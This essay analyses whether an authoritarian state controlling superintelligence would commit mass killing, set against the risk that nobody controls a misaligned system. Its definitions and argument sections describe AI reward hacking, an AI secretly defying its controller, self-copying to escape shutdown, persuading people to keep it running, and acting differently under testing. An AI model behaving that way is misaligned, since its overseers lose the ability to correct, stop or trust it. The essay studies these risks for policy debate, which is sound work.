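# Authoritarian control of superintelligence, mass killing and the danger from misaligned AI

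## The question and the outcomes it compares

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but governments, companies and researchers argue about who should build the first one, and much of that argument concerns China. If an authoritarian state built it first, would that state kill people on a large scale?

Asking whether China would refrain from using a superintelligence for mass killing assumes that China would control it. A government that keeps its missiles in their silos shows restraint because it could launch them. A superintelligence may not be under its builders' control in this way. If its goals differ from the ones they meant to give it, and it is capable enough to outwit them, the choice to kill or spare people is no longer theirs, and it makes no difference whether their government is merciful or murderous.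 If the system does obey, the character of the people giving the orders matters a great deal.

### Terms

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would go well beyond that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. A system would qualify if it designed chips better than the best engineers, planned military campaigns better than any general staff, and was about as good at everything else, but not if it only beat every human at one game.

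An AI is *misaligned* if its goals differ from what its builders or controllers intended. This can happen even when everyone is careful. In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, developers reward a system for behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Developers also see only what the system does, not why, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that current AIs knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. A misaligned AI could do harm without malice, and they quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with engineers about to flood land with an anthill on it for a hydroelectric scheme.

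An AI is *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what its controller wants, whether that is good or bad. The *controller* is the person, group or state whose instructions the AI actually follows. Suppose a security ministry asks the AI it controls for a list of everyone likely to join a protest. An intent-aligned AI would try to compile an accurate list. If the AI secretly left off half the names because its own goals included protecting protesters, it would be misaligned, even though the people it left off would benefit. Whether intent alignment is good therefore depends on what the controller wants.

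*Loss of control* is a situation in which no human or state can direct, correct or stop an AI. For example, engineers might notice a system diverting computing power for its own purposes, order a shutdown, and then discover that copies are already running on servers abroad. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to escape control in some such way, because being switched off would defeat almost any aim it had. It might also persuade people to leave it running. Loss of control is different from misalignment. A chatbot that games its tests is misaligned, but its developers can still turn it off.

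A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including nuclear powers. The usual example is using AI to defeat nuclear deterrence. A country with nuclear weapons is hard to coerce because some of its missiles would survive a first strike. It would lose that protection if a rival's AI could locate every submarine and mobile launcher, or run a missile defence that let nothing through. Whether AI could do this is disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could thwart such attacks and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead quickly.

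The holder of such an advantage need not be a state. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes a *human takeover*, in which a group of humans seizes power using AI that obeys them, from an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize power themselves, acting on their own goals.

### Five outcomes

With these terms in place, the possibilities under comparison come down to five:

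1. Nobody builds a superintelligence.
2. One's own state controls it.
3. A rival authoritarian state controls it and spares people, leaving them alive and free.
4. That rival state controls it and subjugates or kills people.
5. Nobody controls it.

The first outcome covers two different worlds, one where states agree to stop and one where the technology stalls. Most researchers expect neither if work continues. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many forecasts have since moved to earlier dates. AI at that level would not yet be superintelligent, but Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence could follow quickly.

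What counts as the second outcome depends on who is asking. The forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* was written by a citizen of neither the United States nor China, who wonders why an AGI loyal to the American government should be better for such a person than one loyal to the Chinese Communist Party. Most of the world's population is in the same position, because every plausible controller is a foreign state. The second outcome also does not guarantee decent treatment for citizens of the winning state. Rendall and colleagues note that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home.

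The fourth outcome combines subjugation and mass killing, which later comparisons must separate. *Subjugation* means that a population survives under rule it can neither influence nor leave. *Mass killing* is the intentional killing of large numbers of noncombatants, though datasets use different thresholds for "large". A regime can kill some people to subjugate the rest. Superintelligence also raises the prospect of *lock-in*, the fixing of a political order or set of values for a very long time, perhaps permanently. Past tyrannies ended when rulers died or armies changed sides, and an obedient superintelligence might prevent a tyranny from ending in some of these ways.

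The fifth outcome is not necessarily extinction, though many writers read it that way. Bales describes three ways in which people could lose power to AI, none of which is the same as everyone dying. In domination, AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the ability to build decent lives, or even to find food and shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity as a whole loses its influence over where civilisation goes. Disenfranchisement does make extinction more likely, because it takes decisions away from beings who care whether humanity continues. Bales also thinks the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to gain extreme power, and he regards the case for expecting that as speculative.

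Bales's definition of disenfranchisement shows how the fourth outcome differs from the fifth. By that definition, humanity keeps its influence even if a single dictator holds all of it. One party's permanent rule would shut out nearly everyone, but some human would still make the decisions and could in principle relent, whereas if nobody controls the system, there may be no one to appeal to.

The phrase "China wins" could describe any of the last three outcomes. Suppose a Chinese laboratory trains a system that surpasses all others and Beijing takes charge of it. The leadership might control the system and leave other countries' people alone, or use it to subjugate or kill them. The system might also be misaligned and escape the leadership's control, in which case China would have won only in the sense of having built it first.

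For a while, even the leadership might not know which of these had happened. Rendall and colleagues note that leading AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response, so a government could wrongly believe it held an obedient system. The outcome could also change, because an AI that starts out aligned may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. A state that had control could then lose it entirely.

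"America wins" is ambiguous in much the same way. To an American it sounds like the second outcome, but it could equally be the fifth. A comparison between "China wins" and "America wins" therefore includes the same unstated disaster on both sides, and much of the disagreement is over how large that shared portion is.

### Why China, and where the race stands

The debate is about China because it is the authoritarian state closest to leading in AI. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported 50 models from the United States and 30 from China, with a 2.7% performance gap between their best systems. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so neither could easily stop the other by force.

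American laboratories lead in AI as of late 2026. According to the research group Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The best Chinese systems are mostly open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to run. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (July 2026), the analyst Chris McGuire judged Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese one.

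Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American policy group SCSP, gives Kimi K3 a score of 158 on this index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 163. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gap would be a little over four months of progress. This conversion is rough. For the period from January 2026, Epoch AI matched an average gap of eight points between the best open and closed models with a lag of only four months, but at 14 points a year the lag would be nearly seven months.

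The gap has also widened at times. By SCSP's approximate figures, it fell from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, then widened to nine by November 2025. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on another index in July 2026 but fell to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

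The size of the gap between Chinese and American AI depends heavily on how it is measured. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in a state-owned newspaper, put the gap in October at around 3%, the lowest on record. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government institutes, covered skills closer to military use, including whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The second comparison is probably more informative for anyone worried about a decisive strategic advantage.

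The most recent news points to a wider gap. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. American companies have also become better at blocking distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a more capable one. According to unnamed insiders cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese company Z.AI is late with its next flagship model, which may not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. They also say Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing altogether. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to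 nine months. Distillation requires a better model to learn from, so to whatever extent Chinese companies have relied on it, it has been a way to keep up rather than take the lead.

A Chinese lead is therefore hypothetical, but not far-fetched. A seven-month lag is short by the standards of military technology, and theft or a research breakthrough could close it. One commenter on the forum post argued that people rarely face a choice between AGI in America and AGI in China, and that the realistic choice is more often between America getting AGI six to twelve months before China and getting it three to six months before. Whether a head start of that size is a decisive advantage depends on how fast AI improves once it does the research itself.

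The phrase "China builds it" rests on two further assumptions. The first is that the state would control what a company had made. SCSP finds documented state use of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect ties for Moonshot, so Beijing's control over Chinese laboratories has to be established case by case. The second is that China is racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, at least judging by what Chinese officials do and say in public, and warn that American talk of a race could provoke one.

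### Where the two sides part

Some argue that it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence, because a misaligned one threatens every state alike. Others think it matters a great deal, because whoever controls a superintelligence will decide whether people die, live in subjugation or stay free.

The same person can hold both of these views. Another commenter on the forum post argued at length for preferring America to China because of rights and elections, then added in parentheses that the country makes no difference if alignment is impossible. Each view depends on a condition, and the two conflict only over which condition is likely to hold and what follows in intermediate cases.

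Four points are in dispute. The first is whether a state could use a misaligned system at all. If it could, even for a time, it would still matter who controlled the system, and a regime might kill a great many people with it before losing control. The second is whether an authoritarian state with a decisive advantage would in fact kill at scale, which separates the third outcome from the worst form of the fourth. The third is whether China and the United States are equally likely to keep a superintelligence under control. If they aren't, it matters who builds it even to someone who fears only the fifth outcome. The fourth is how subjugation compares with extinction. A government that accepted the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" would run a considerable risk of losing control of its own AI to keep a rival from winning, while one that preferred survival under foreign rule to extinction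 would have reason to accept much less risk.

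## The view that a misaligned superintelligence threatens every state alike

The view that it hardly matters who builds a superintelligence comes from an argument with four premises:

1. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and nobody will have learned by the time somebody builds one.
2. A misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals of its own.
3. Its pursuit of those goals would conflict with human survival, or at least with human control.
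4. No builder is exempt. The system would endanger the state that built it as much as that state's enemies.
5. **Conclusion:** Each state's own interest is that nobody builds a superintelligence.

None of these premises depends on the kind of government, so if they are true, a dictatorship and a democracy have the same reason to stop.

This view depends mostly on the prediction that nobody will have solved alignment in time, not just on the fact that it is unsolved today. Suppose a Chinese laboratory found a reliable method a year before its American rivals and kept it secret. China could then build a superintelligence without the danger of misalignment and America could not, so it would matter a great deal which of them built it.

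### Why every builder might fail

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this prediction most confidently. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die.

Their main reason is that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them part by part. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that training adjusts billions of numbers until the system gives good answers, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. People who liked sugar found energy-rich food and survived, so humans came to like sweetness. Once humans had enough control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which is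 sweet but has no nutritional value. An AI trained to win human approval might likewise acquire a preference that matched approval during training but diverged from it later, when the AI had more power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that people could solve alignment by trial and error, as they solved flight, according to Steven Adler's *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But engineers can only run trials while the AI is too weak to kill everyone, and their methods must already work by the time it is strong enough. Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, compares the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where tests on Earth only approximate the real conditions. A space agency that loses a probe can build another, but a failed superintelligence may leave nobody to try again. This difficulty comes from the technology, so a laboratory in Beijing would face it as much as one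 in San Francisco.

There are good reasons to doubt that failure is so nearly certain. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes. Developers might also use each generation of AI to help align the next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones. Kraus thinks they assume a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs too powerful to stop, without making clear why they expect one. If capabilities rise in small steps, even the first dangerous system will be only a little stronger than one engineers have already tested.

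The premise that a misaligned system's goals would conflict with ours is also uncertain. Hawking's anthill example illustrates how an AI could harm people without malice. Rendall and colleagues add that power, resources and a better chance of survival would help an AI achieve almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals could all end up competing with people. Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right. Rendall and colleagues reply that this is contested, and that an AI could recognise what was right without acting on it. They also cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who concluded that the evidence does not justify near-certainty in either direction about whether AIs that seek power for their own ends are a large existential risk.

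Even an AI with hostile aims would have to succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares liken a fight between humanity and a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 meeting a modern army. Kraus is less sure, because by then there could be billions of other capable AI agents, and people could use some of them to watch for plots. (How many people an AI takeover would kill is a further question, which a later section takes up.)

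### Who holds the view, and how firmly

People who hold this view differ in how certain they are that the builder would lose control, and their conclusions differ accordingly.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat this threat as close to certain. In *Aligned to whom?*, on their book's website, they call the question of whose values an AI should have "moot" because nobody can give an AI any particular goals. They write that superintelligence is "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp", meaning that creating it doesn't give anyone control of it.

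*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on the website, concludes that no government that understood the threat would want to race. It gives the example of North Korea, which defied international law to build nuclear weapons but has not fired them at its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear holocaust. A leader who did not understand the threat could still be deterred if the United States, China, Russia and others made clear that they would treat any attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to their own lives.

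In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He criticises a strategy proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and use it to gain military superiority. Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes.

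Tegmark concludes that each government, purely out of self-interest, should stop its own companies from building uncontrollable AGI. Countries already test drugs and aircraft for the same reason. Regulators require jet engines to have a less than 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and Tegmark wants AGI developers to offer quantitative guarantees too. The United States and China could make an agreement after each had acted at home.

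This makes the argument attractive, because a government that stops for its own sake does not first have to trust its rival. But the argument describes what governments would do if they accepted Tegmark's premise, which implies that the winner of an AI race would lose along with everyone else. The American government doesn't appear to accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which the New York Times reported in September 2026.

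Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the technology, makes a more cautious claim in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a May 2023 essay in TIME. She writes that with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself", which can make rushing the losing move. She imagines a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one of them considers sprinting because he thinks that Bob might sprint and that he could do it more carefully than Bob.

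Grace argues that whether sprinting makes sense depends on several things, including how much safer a slower pace is and whether coming second means "a small loss or major disaster". The last condition means that who wins can still matter. If coming second meant permanent foreign rule, someone might reasonably take more risks to come first.

Grace's later essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), is still more careful. She imagines cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each hoping to get the prize before its enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy agents. She argues that other cities' haste is not evidence about the contents. Similarly, if China is racing, its speed would not show that going fast is in America's interest, or in China's.

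Rendall and colleagues set the danger beside two older ones. A race to superintelligence carries three risks for the United States:

- **Defeat.** At most one side can win, and it might be China.
- **War.** A race would push states to automate military decisions, perhaps including nuclear ones, and would leave them less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides could go to war expecting to win. If one side seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, the other might risk a nuclear war to prevent it.
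- **Loss of control.** A race would leave less time for alignment research, draw money and people away from it, and make cooperation on safety harder. Secrecy would also limit public debate about the dangers.

Rendall and colleagues list both loss of control and defeat as risks, but only loss of control supports the argument from shared danger. The risk of defeat assumes that it matters who wins, and losing to China would be little to fear if a Chinese system would escape China's control anyway. They can consistently list both because they think loss of control is a serious possibility but say it is not a foregone conclusion.

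Rendall and colleagues also consider the reply that a lead would make America safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could use part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues answer that the US government would have to choose to use its lead that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about alignment. They also doubt that China would do nothing while America pulled ahead.

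### Why a decisive weapon endangers its owner

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to show that racing is dangerous without estimating how likely loss of control is. They take over the assumptions of people who favour a race and ask what else follows from them. On loss of control, their reasoning goes like this:

1. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Otherwise a state that came second could catch up.
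2. To give that advantage, the system would have to overcome a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.
3. Such a system would probably be an agent that pursues goals and acts on its own, since autonomous action is a large part of its military value.
4. If its builder lost control of it, a system able to defeat any army in the world could defeat the builder's army too.
5. The advantage would also require a very rapid jump in capability. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up, steal the research or attack before the lead became decisive.
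6. A rapid jump is when control is hardest. Methods that worked on earlier systems might fail on one many times more capable, and there would be little time to invent new ones.
7. So the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also make loss of control more damaging and more likely.

A nuclear missile never raised this problem in the same form. It could destroy Moscow or Washington, but it could not decide which.

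The claim about damage is the more convincing half of the argument. An autonomous American system that could find every Chinese submarine and disable every Chinese missile could presumably do much the same to American forces. This danger arises because the system can act on its own. If the United States instead relied on software that only located submarines, and naval officers decided whether to attack, a software failure might leave the officers blind or badly misled, but the software could not attack anything itself. People who want a military lead without the danger could therefore try to build such tools, though a rival autonomous system might outpace them.

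Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that losing control is more likely after a sudden jump than after slow progress, but they don't show how likely it is in either case. They decline to estimate the probability, yet their summary describes it as high. Someone who put the risk at 1% with slow progress and 5% with a jump could accept every step of their argument about likelihood and still think the gamble worthwhile.

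Scott Alexander makes a similar argument from the history of technology in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. No country changed the balance of power by getting electricity or cars first, and every developed country now has both. If AI is like that, coming second does little harm. The race is worth winning only if AI might improve so fast that a country six months behind finds its rival with fusion power and starships. But at that speed, nobody would have time to debug the system between one level of ability and the next. Alexander doubts that AI will improve this fast while computing power is the bottleneck. He criticizes people who dismiss alignment because they see AI as an ordinary technology, but then refuse to slow down because they think America must win the race.

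A state could also lose control of an AI system that was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not to give the state a decisive advantage. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* (2025), a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that wrecking civilisation may take less power than reordering it to suit one country. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but could not impose the governments it wanted. An AI might be able to destabilise the world without being able to give the United States control of China, or China control of the United States, with losses the winner would accept.

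### What if misalignment is not certain?

Someone can accept that racing to build a superintelligence is dangerous and still think it matters who builds it. The claim that it makes no difference holds in full only if loss of control is nearly certain, and simple algebra shows that the claim weakens quickly as loss of control becomes less likely.

Let *p* be the probability that whoever builds a superintelligence loses control of it, and assume for now that *p* is the same for America and China. To some particular person, let *A* be the value of a world in which America controls the system, *C* the value of one in which China does, and *D* the value of one in which nobody does. The expected value of each country building it is then:

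- America builds it: (1 − *p*)*A* + *pD*
- China builds it: (1 − *p*)*C* + *pD*

The difference between them is (1 − *p*)(*A* − *C*). The disaster term cancels because both countries would face the same risk of disaster. This leaves the difference in value between American and Chinese control, multiplied by the chance that anyone is in control.

Even if the chance of disaster from misalignment is 95%, it matters which government controls the superintelligence in the other 5% of cases. If one government would kill 100 million people with an obedient superintelligence and the other would kill nobody, the choice between them would change the expected number of deaths by five million. If the chance of disaster is 20%, the choice matters in 80% of cases.

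Yudkowsky and Soares concede something close to this. They write that if AI had a 95% chance of bringing its creator wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, some state might be reckless enough to try it, but they think those odds are wrong. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky put the journalist Kevin Roose's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5%. At that probability, who controls the AI matters only a two-hundredth as much as it would without the risk, so Yudkowsky has little reason to dwell on it.

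Adler divides the book's case into three claims: that a superintelligence would have unintended goals, that those goals would be best achieved without thriving humans, and that it would be capable of killing everyone. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put the chance that all three are true at about 51%. To reach 95%, they would need to be more than 98% sure of each.

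Many AI researchers seem to be well short of this. When Grace surveyed more than 550 of them in 2022, nearly half thought that high-level machine intelligence had at least a 10% chance of extremely bad effects, such as human extinction. In the larger 2023 survey, according to Rendall and colleagues, 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Neither question was about how likely a builder is to lose control of a superintelligence, so the answers are only a rough guide. But they suggest that many researchers who take the danger seriously should also care who controls a superintelligence.

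A defender of the shared-danger view can reply that a race might raise *p*, for the reasons Rendall and colleagues give. The harder both countries tried to control the superintelligence, the less likely either would be to succeed. This is a good argument against racing, but who won would still matter unless the race pushed *p* close to 100%.

The conclusion that nobody should build a superintelligence can hold even at much lower probabilities of extinction. Adler is not sure that Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but thinks even a 1–2% chance of killing everyone would be outlandish to accept if people could do anything about it. A government may not believe it can, however. Katzke and Futerman describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If that government regarded Chinese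 domination as no better than human extinction, it would go ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk.

Suppose, in this example, that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and that it would not build a superintelligence if America did. If America held back, there would be a 2% chance of an uncontrolled superintelligence and an 18% chance of one under Chinese control. By building one, America would eliminate the risk of Chinese control but raise the risk of an uncontrolled superintelligence from 2% to 10%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse extinction is than subjugation, as well as on the probabilities.

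Even a government that would make this trade has reason to want its rival's system to stay under control. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a state that discovered how to align one would have an incentive to share the method. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, while the two countries had those weapons aimed at each other.

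## The view that it matters which state controls superintelligence

The argument that it matters who builds a superintelligence starts from the possibility that the system will obey its builder. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic might build such a system, has made a similar argument in three essays.

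Aschenbrenner and Amodei both take misalignment seriously. Aschenbrenner expects "extreme safety risks" once AI is rapidly improving itself, and Amodei wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models. But both think engineers have a reasonable chance of keeping control of AI, so they give a lot of weight to scenarios in which people control it.

### How a dictatorship could become permanent

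Dictators have always needed people to read the mail, guard the prisons and fire on crowds, and any of those people can refuse, leak information or change sides. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that this dependence limits how repressive a government can be, because people are only willing to be so inhumane, and that an autocracy that relied on AI instead would not have that limit.

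Aschenbrenner imagines one leader policing a country with millions of robots programmed for perfect obedience, leaving "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions". In the later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei worries that a fully automated drone army might follow unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to question.

A government that already has armed police could automate much of its repression with software alone, without robots, perhaps well before anyone builds a superintelligence. The blog post *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* points out that one percent of East Germany's population served as informants, in addition to the full-time staff of the Stasi, the secret police. AI agents could do that work without leaking, blowing the whistle or disobeying an illegal order.

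All of this assumes that the machines are intent-aligned. If a dictator replaced his officers with misaligned robots, the robots might mutiny too, and their mutiny would be more dangerous. It also assumes that the dictator wants unconditional obedience, which he probably would. Amodei proposes that autonomous weapons should be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers, or that judges should be able to switch them off. A dictator would have little reason to adopt such a rule, though a democracy might.

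Surveillance works before there is a crowd to fire on. Opponents of a regime can do little until they find each other. Amodei writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that repressive governments survive by denying people common knowledge. Everyone may privately think the emperor has no clothes without knowing that everyone else thinks so.

A powerful AI could keep things that way. Amodei suggests that it could break into almost any computer system, read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who have never said so outright. Aschenbrenner adds that it could detect lies almost perfectly. The system would only have to catch enough dissidents, early enough, to stop the rest from organising. Propaganda would also leave fewer dissidents to catch. Amodei thinks an AI agent that had known someone for years could shape their opinions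 far more powerfully than an app like TikTok can.

AI could help dissidents too. In a 2024 essay, Amodei imagines giving everyone a superhuman version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia. But this only works if dictators can't block or censor it. Amodei's hope that AI will favour freedom everywhere also depends on who controls the most powerful systems, and he assumes that democracies will.

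With a decisive strategic advantage, a regime that was already safe from its own people would also be safe from foreign armies. Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army, the world's fourth-largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

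Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20- or 30-year lead that the coalition had. America's average lead of seven months would equal about six years, which is much less obviously decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be decisive if AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it in that time. Amodei goes further and writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War, a gap of several centuries.

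However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that mouse-sized drones could sabotage an enemy's missiles and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99%. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% would have caused three nuclear explosions, so a country relying on missile defence against a nuclear attack would need a far better defence than Israel's.

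Amodei is less sure that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, but he doesn't want to rely on the deterrent holding. He suggests that AI could also be used to manipulate the people who operate the weapons or hack the satellites that detect launches. A state might also take over another through surveillance and propaganda alone, without a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. The countermeasures that Fearon expects to protect missiles and submarines would not help much against this kind of takeover.

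If everything worked, the regime would have little to fear from mutiny, revolution or invasion. Its ruler would still die, though perhaps not soon, since Amodei thinks AI might greatly extend human life. Succession is probably the weakest step in the argument. Even perfectly obedient machines would need rules for whom to obey after the leader's death, and for what to do if two members of the leadership gave opposite orders. The ruling party would have to write those rules in advance, and if it got them right, the regime could outlast its founders.

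Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants societies to keep experimenting and correcting their mistakes. His argument therefore doesn't rest only on a belief that Western values are better, which makes it harder to dismiss as patriotism. Someone who thought the Chinese Communist Party's values were as good as America's could still fear making either set permanent. By the same reasoning, Americans should not lock in their own values, and Aschenbrenner says that anyone who held such power would find it hard to resist using it.

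### Conquest, influence and permanent rule at home

People who say that China must not win may fear conquest, Chinese influence over the whole world, or permanent dictatorship inside China. These outcomes have different preconditions, and an American lead would prevent some of them better than others.

Conquest requires something close to a decisive strategic advantage. A rival with comparable AI could prevent it by meeting drones with drones and cyberattacks with cyberdefence. Amodei accepts this but fears the balance would not last. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader might extend its lead until nobody could catch up.

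Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know whether the Chinese Communist Party would use such an advantage for conquest, and that it might leave other countries alone. He is unwilling to rely on this, given the Party's treatment of the Uyghurs and Hong Kong, its threats against Taiwan and the tens of millions who died under Mao.

Influencing other countries takes less power than subjugating them. A country with the best AI could attract allies, write technical standards and supply the systems that other governments run on. Amodei notes that China already exports surveillance technology to other autocracies, but the strategy he recommends for democracies also aims at worldwide influence. In his 2024 essay, a coalition of democracies would combine military superiority with an offer to share AI's benefits, until its adversaries preferred to "give up competing with democracies". A country under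 that kind of pressure keeps its own government and can bargain, delay or refuse, so influence alone is not subjugation. It could become subjugation if AI persuasion grew too strong for people to resist.

A government does not need a lead in AI to make its rule at home permanent. Amodei warns that even if several powers had equally good AI and none could overpower the others, each could repress its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He thinks this may be the default outcome within China, and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. If China built sufficiently capable AI two years after America, it could still automate its police then, and Chinese citizens might still be living under a dictatorship that they could never remove.

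Aschenbrenner and Amodei have different plans for this. Aschenbrenner would wait until America was clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous technology, and in return America would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and guarantee "noninterference in their affairs". This might protect other countries from conquest. But unless the deal also kept the Party from having powerful AI, it would permit the robot police and total surveillance that Aschenbrenner describes.

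In 2024 Amodei wrote that democracies should set the terms on which the world gets powerful AI, partly to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. In a January 2026 essay he went further and raised the possibility that autocracy is not an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. That position addresses the fear that autocrats could rule their own countries permanently, but it also gives the Chinese leadership good reason to regard an American victory as the end of its power.

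American officials have embraced the race without saying clearly which of these outcomes they want to prevent. In 2024, according to Rendall and colleagues, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration published a plan in 2025 titled *Winning the Race* and has said it is pursuing "global AI dominance". In September 2026 the president said America was leading China "and all others, and will continue to do so". "Dominance" could mean security from conquest, a large share of the world market, or the power to dictate to everyone else.

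American policy hasn't consistently matched these words either. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The November 2026 rule on overseas computing power, however, tightens restrictions.

### Whether a lead would buy time for safety

Aschenbrenner's argument that a country could use part of its lead to improve safety applies even to people who worry mainly about misalignment. He expects the most dangerous period to come when AI systems are rapidly designing better ones. A country with a two-year lead could then delay by six months to be more confident of safety, or move a large fraction of its computing power from making AI more capable to aligning it. A country only two months ahead would feel it had no time for either.

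Aschenbrenner prefers keeping a lead to signing a treaty because he thinks a treaty would collapse. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left America and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be far less stable, because the first country to cheat would dominate the rest. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be unstable for the same reason if a few months' head start could be decisive.

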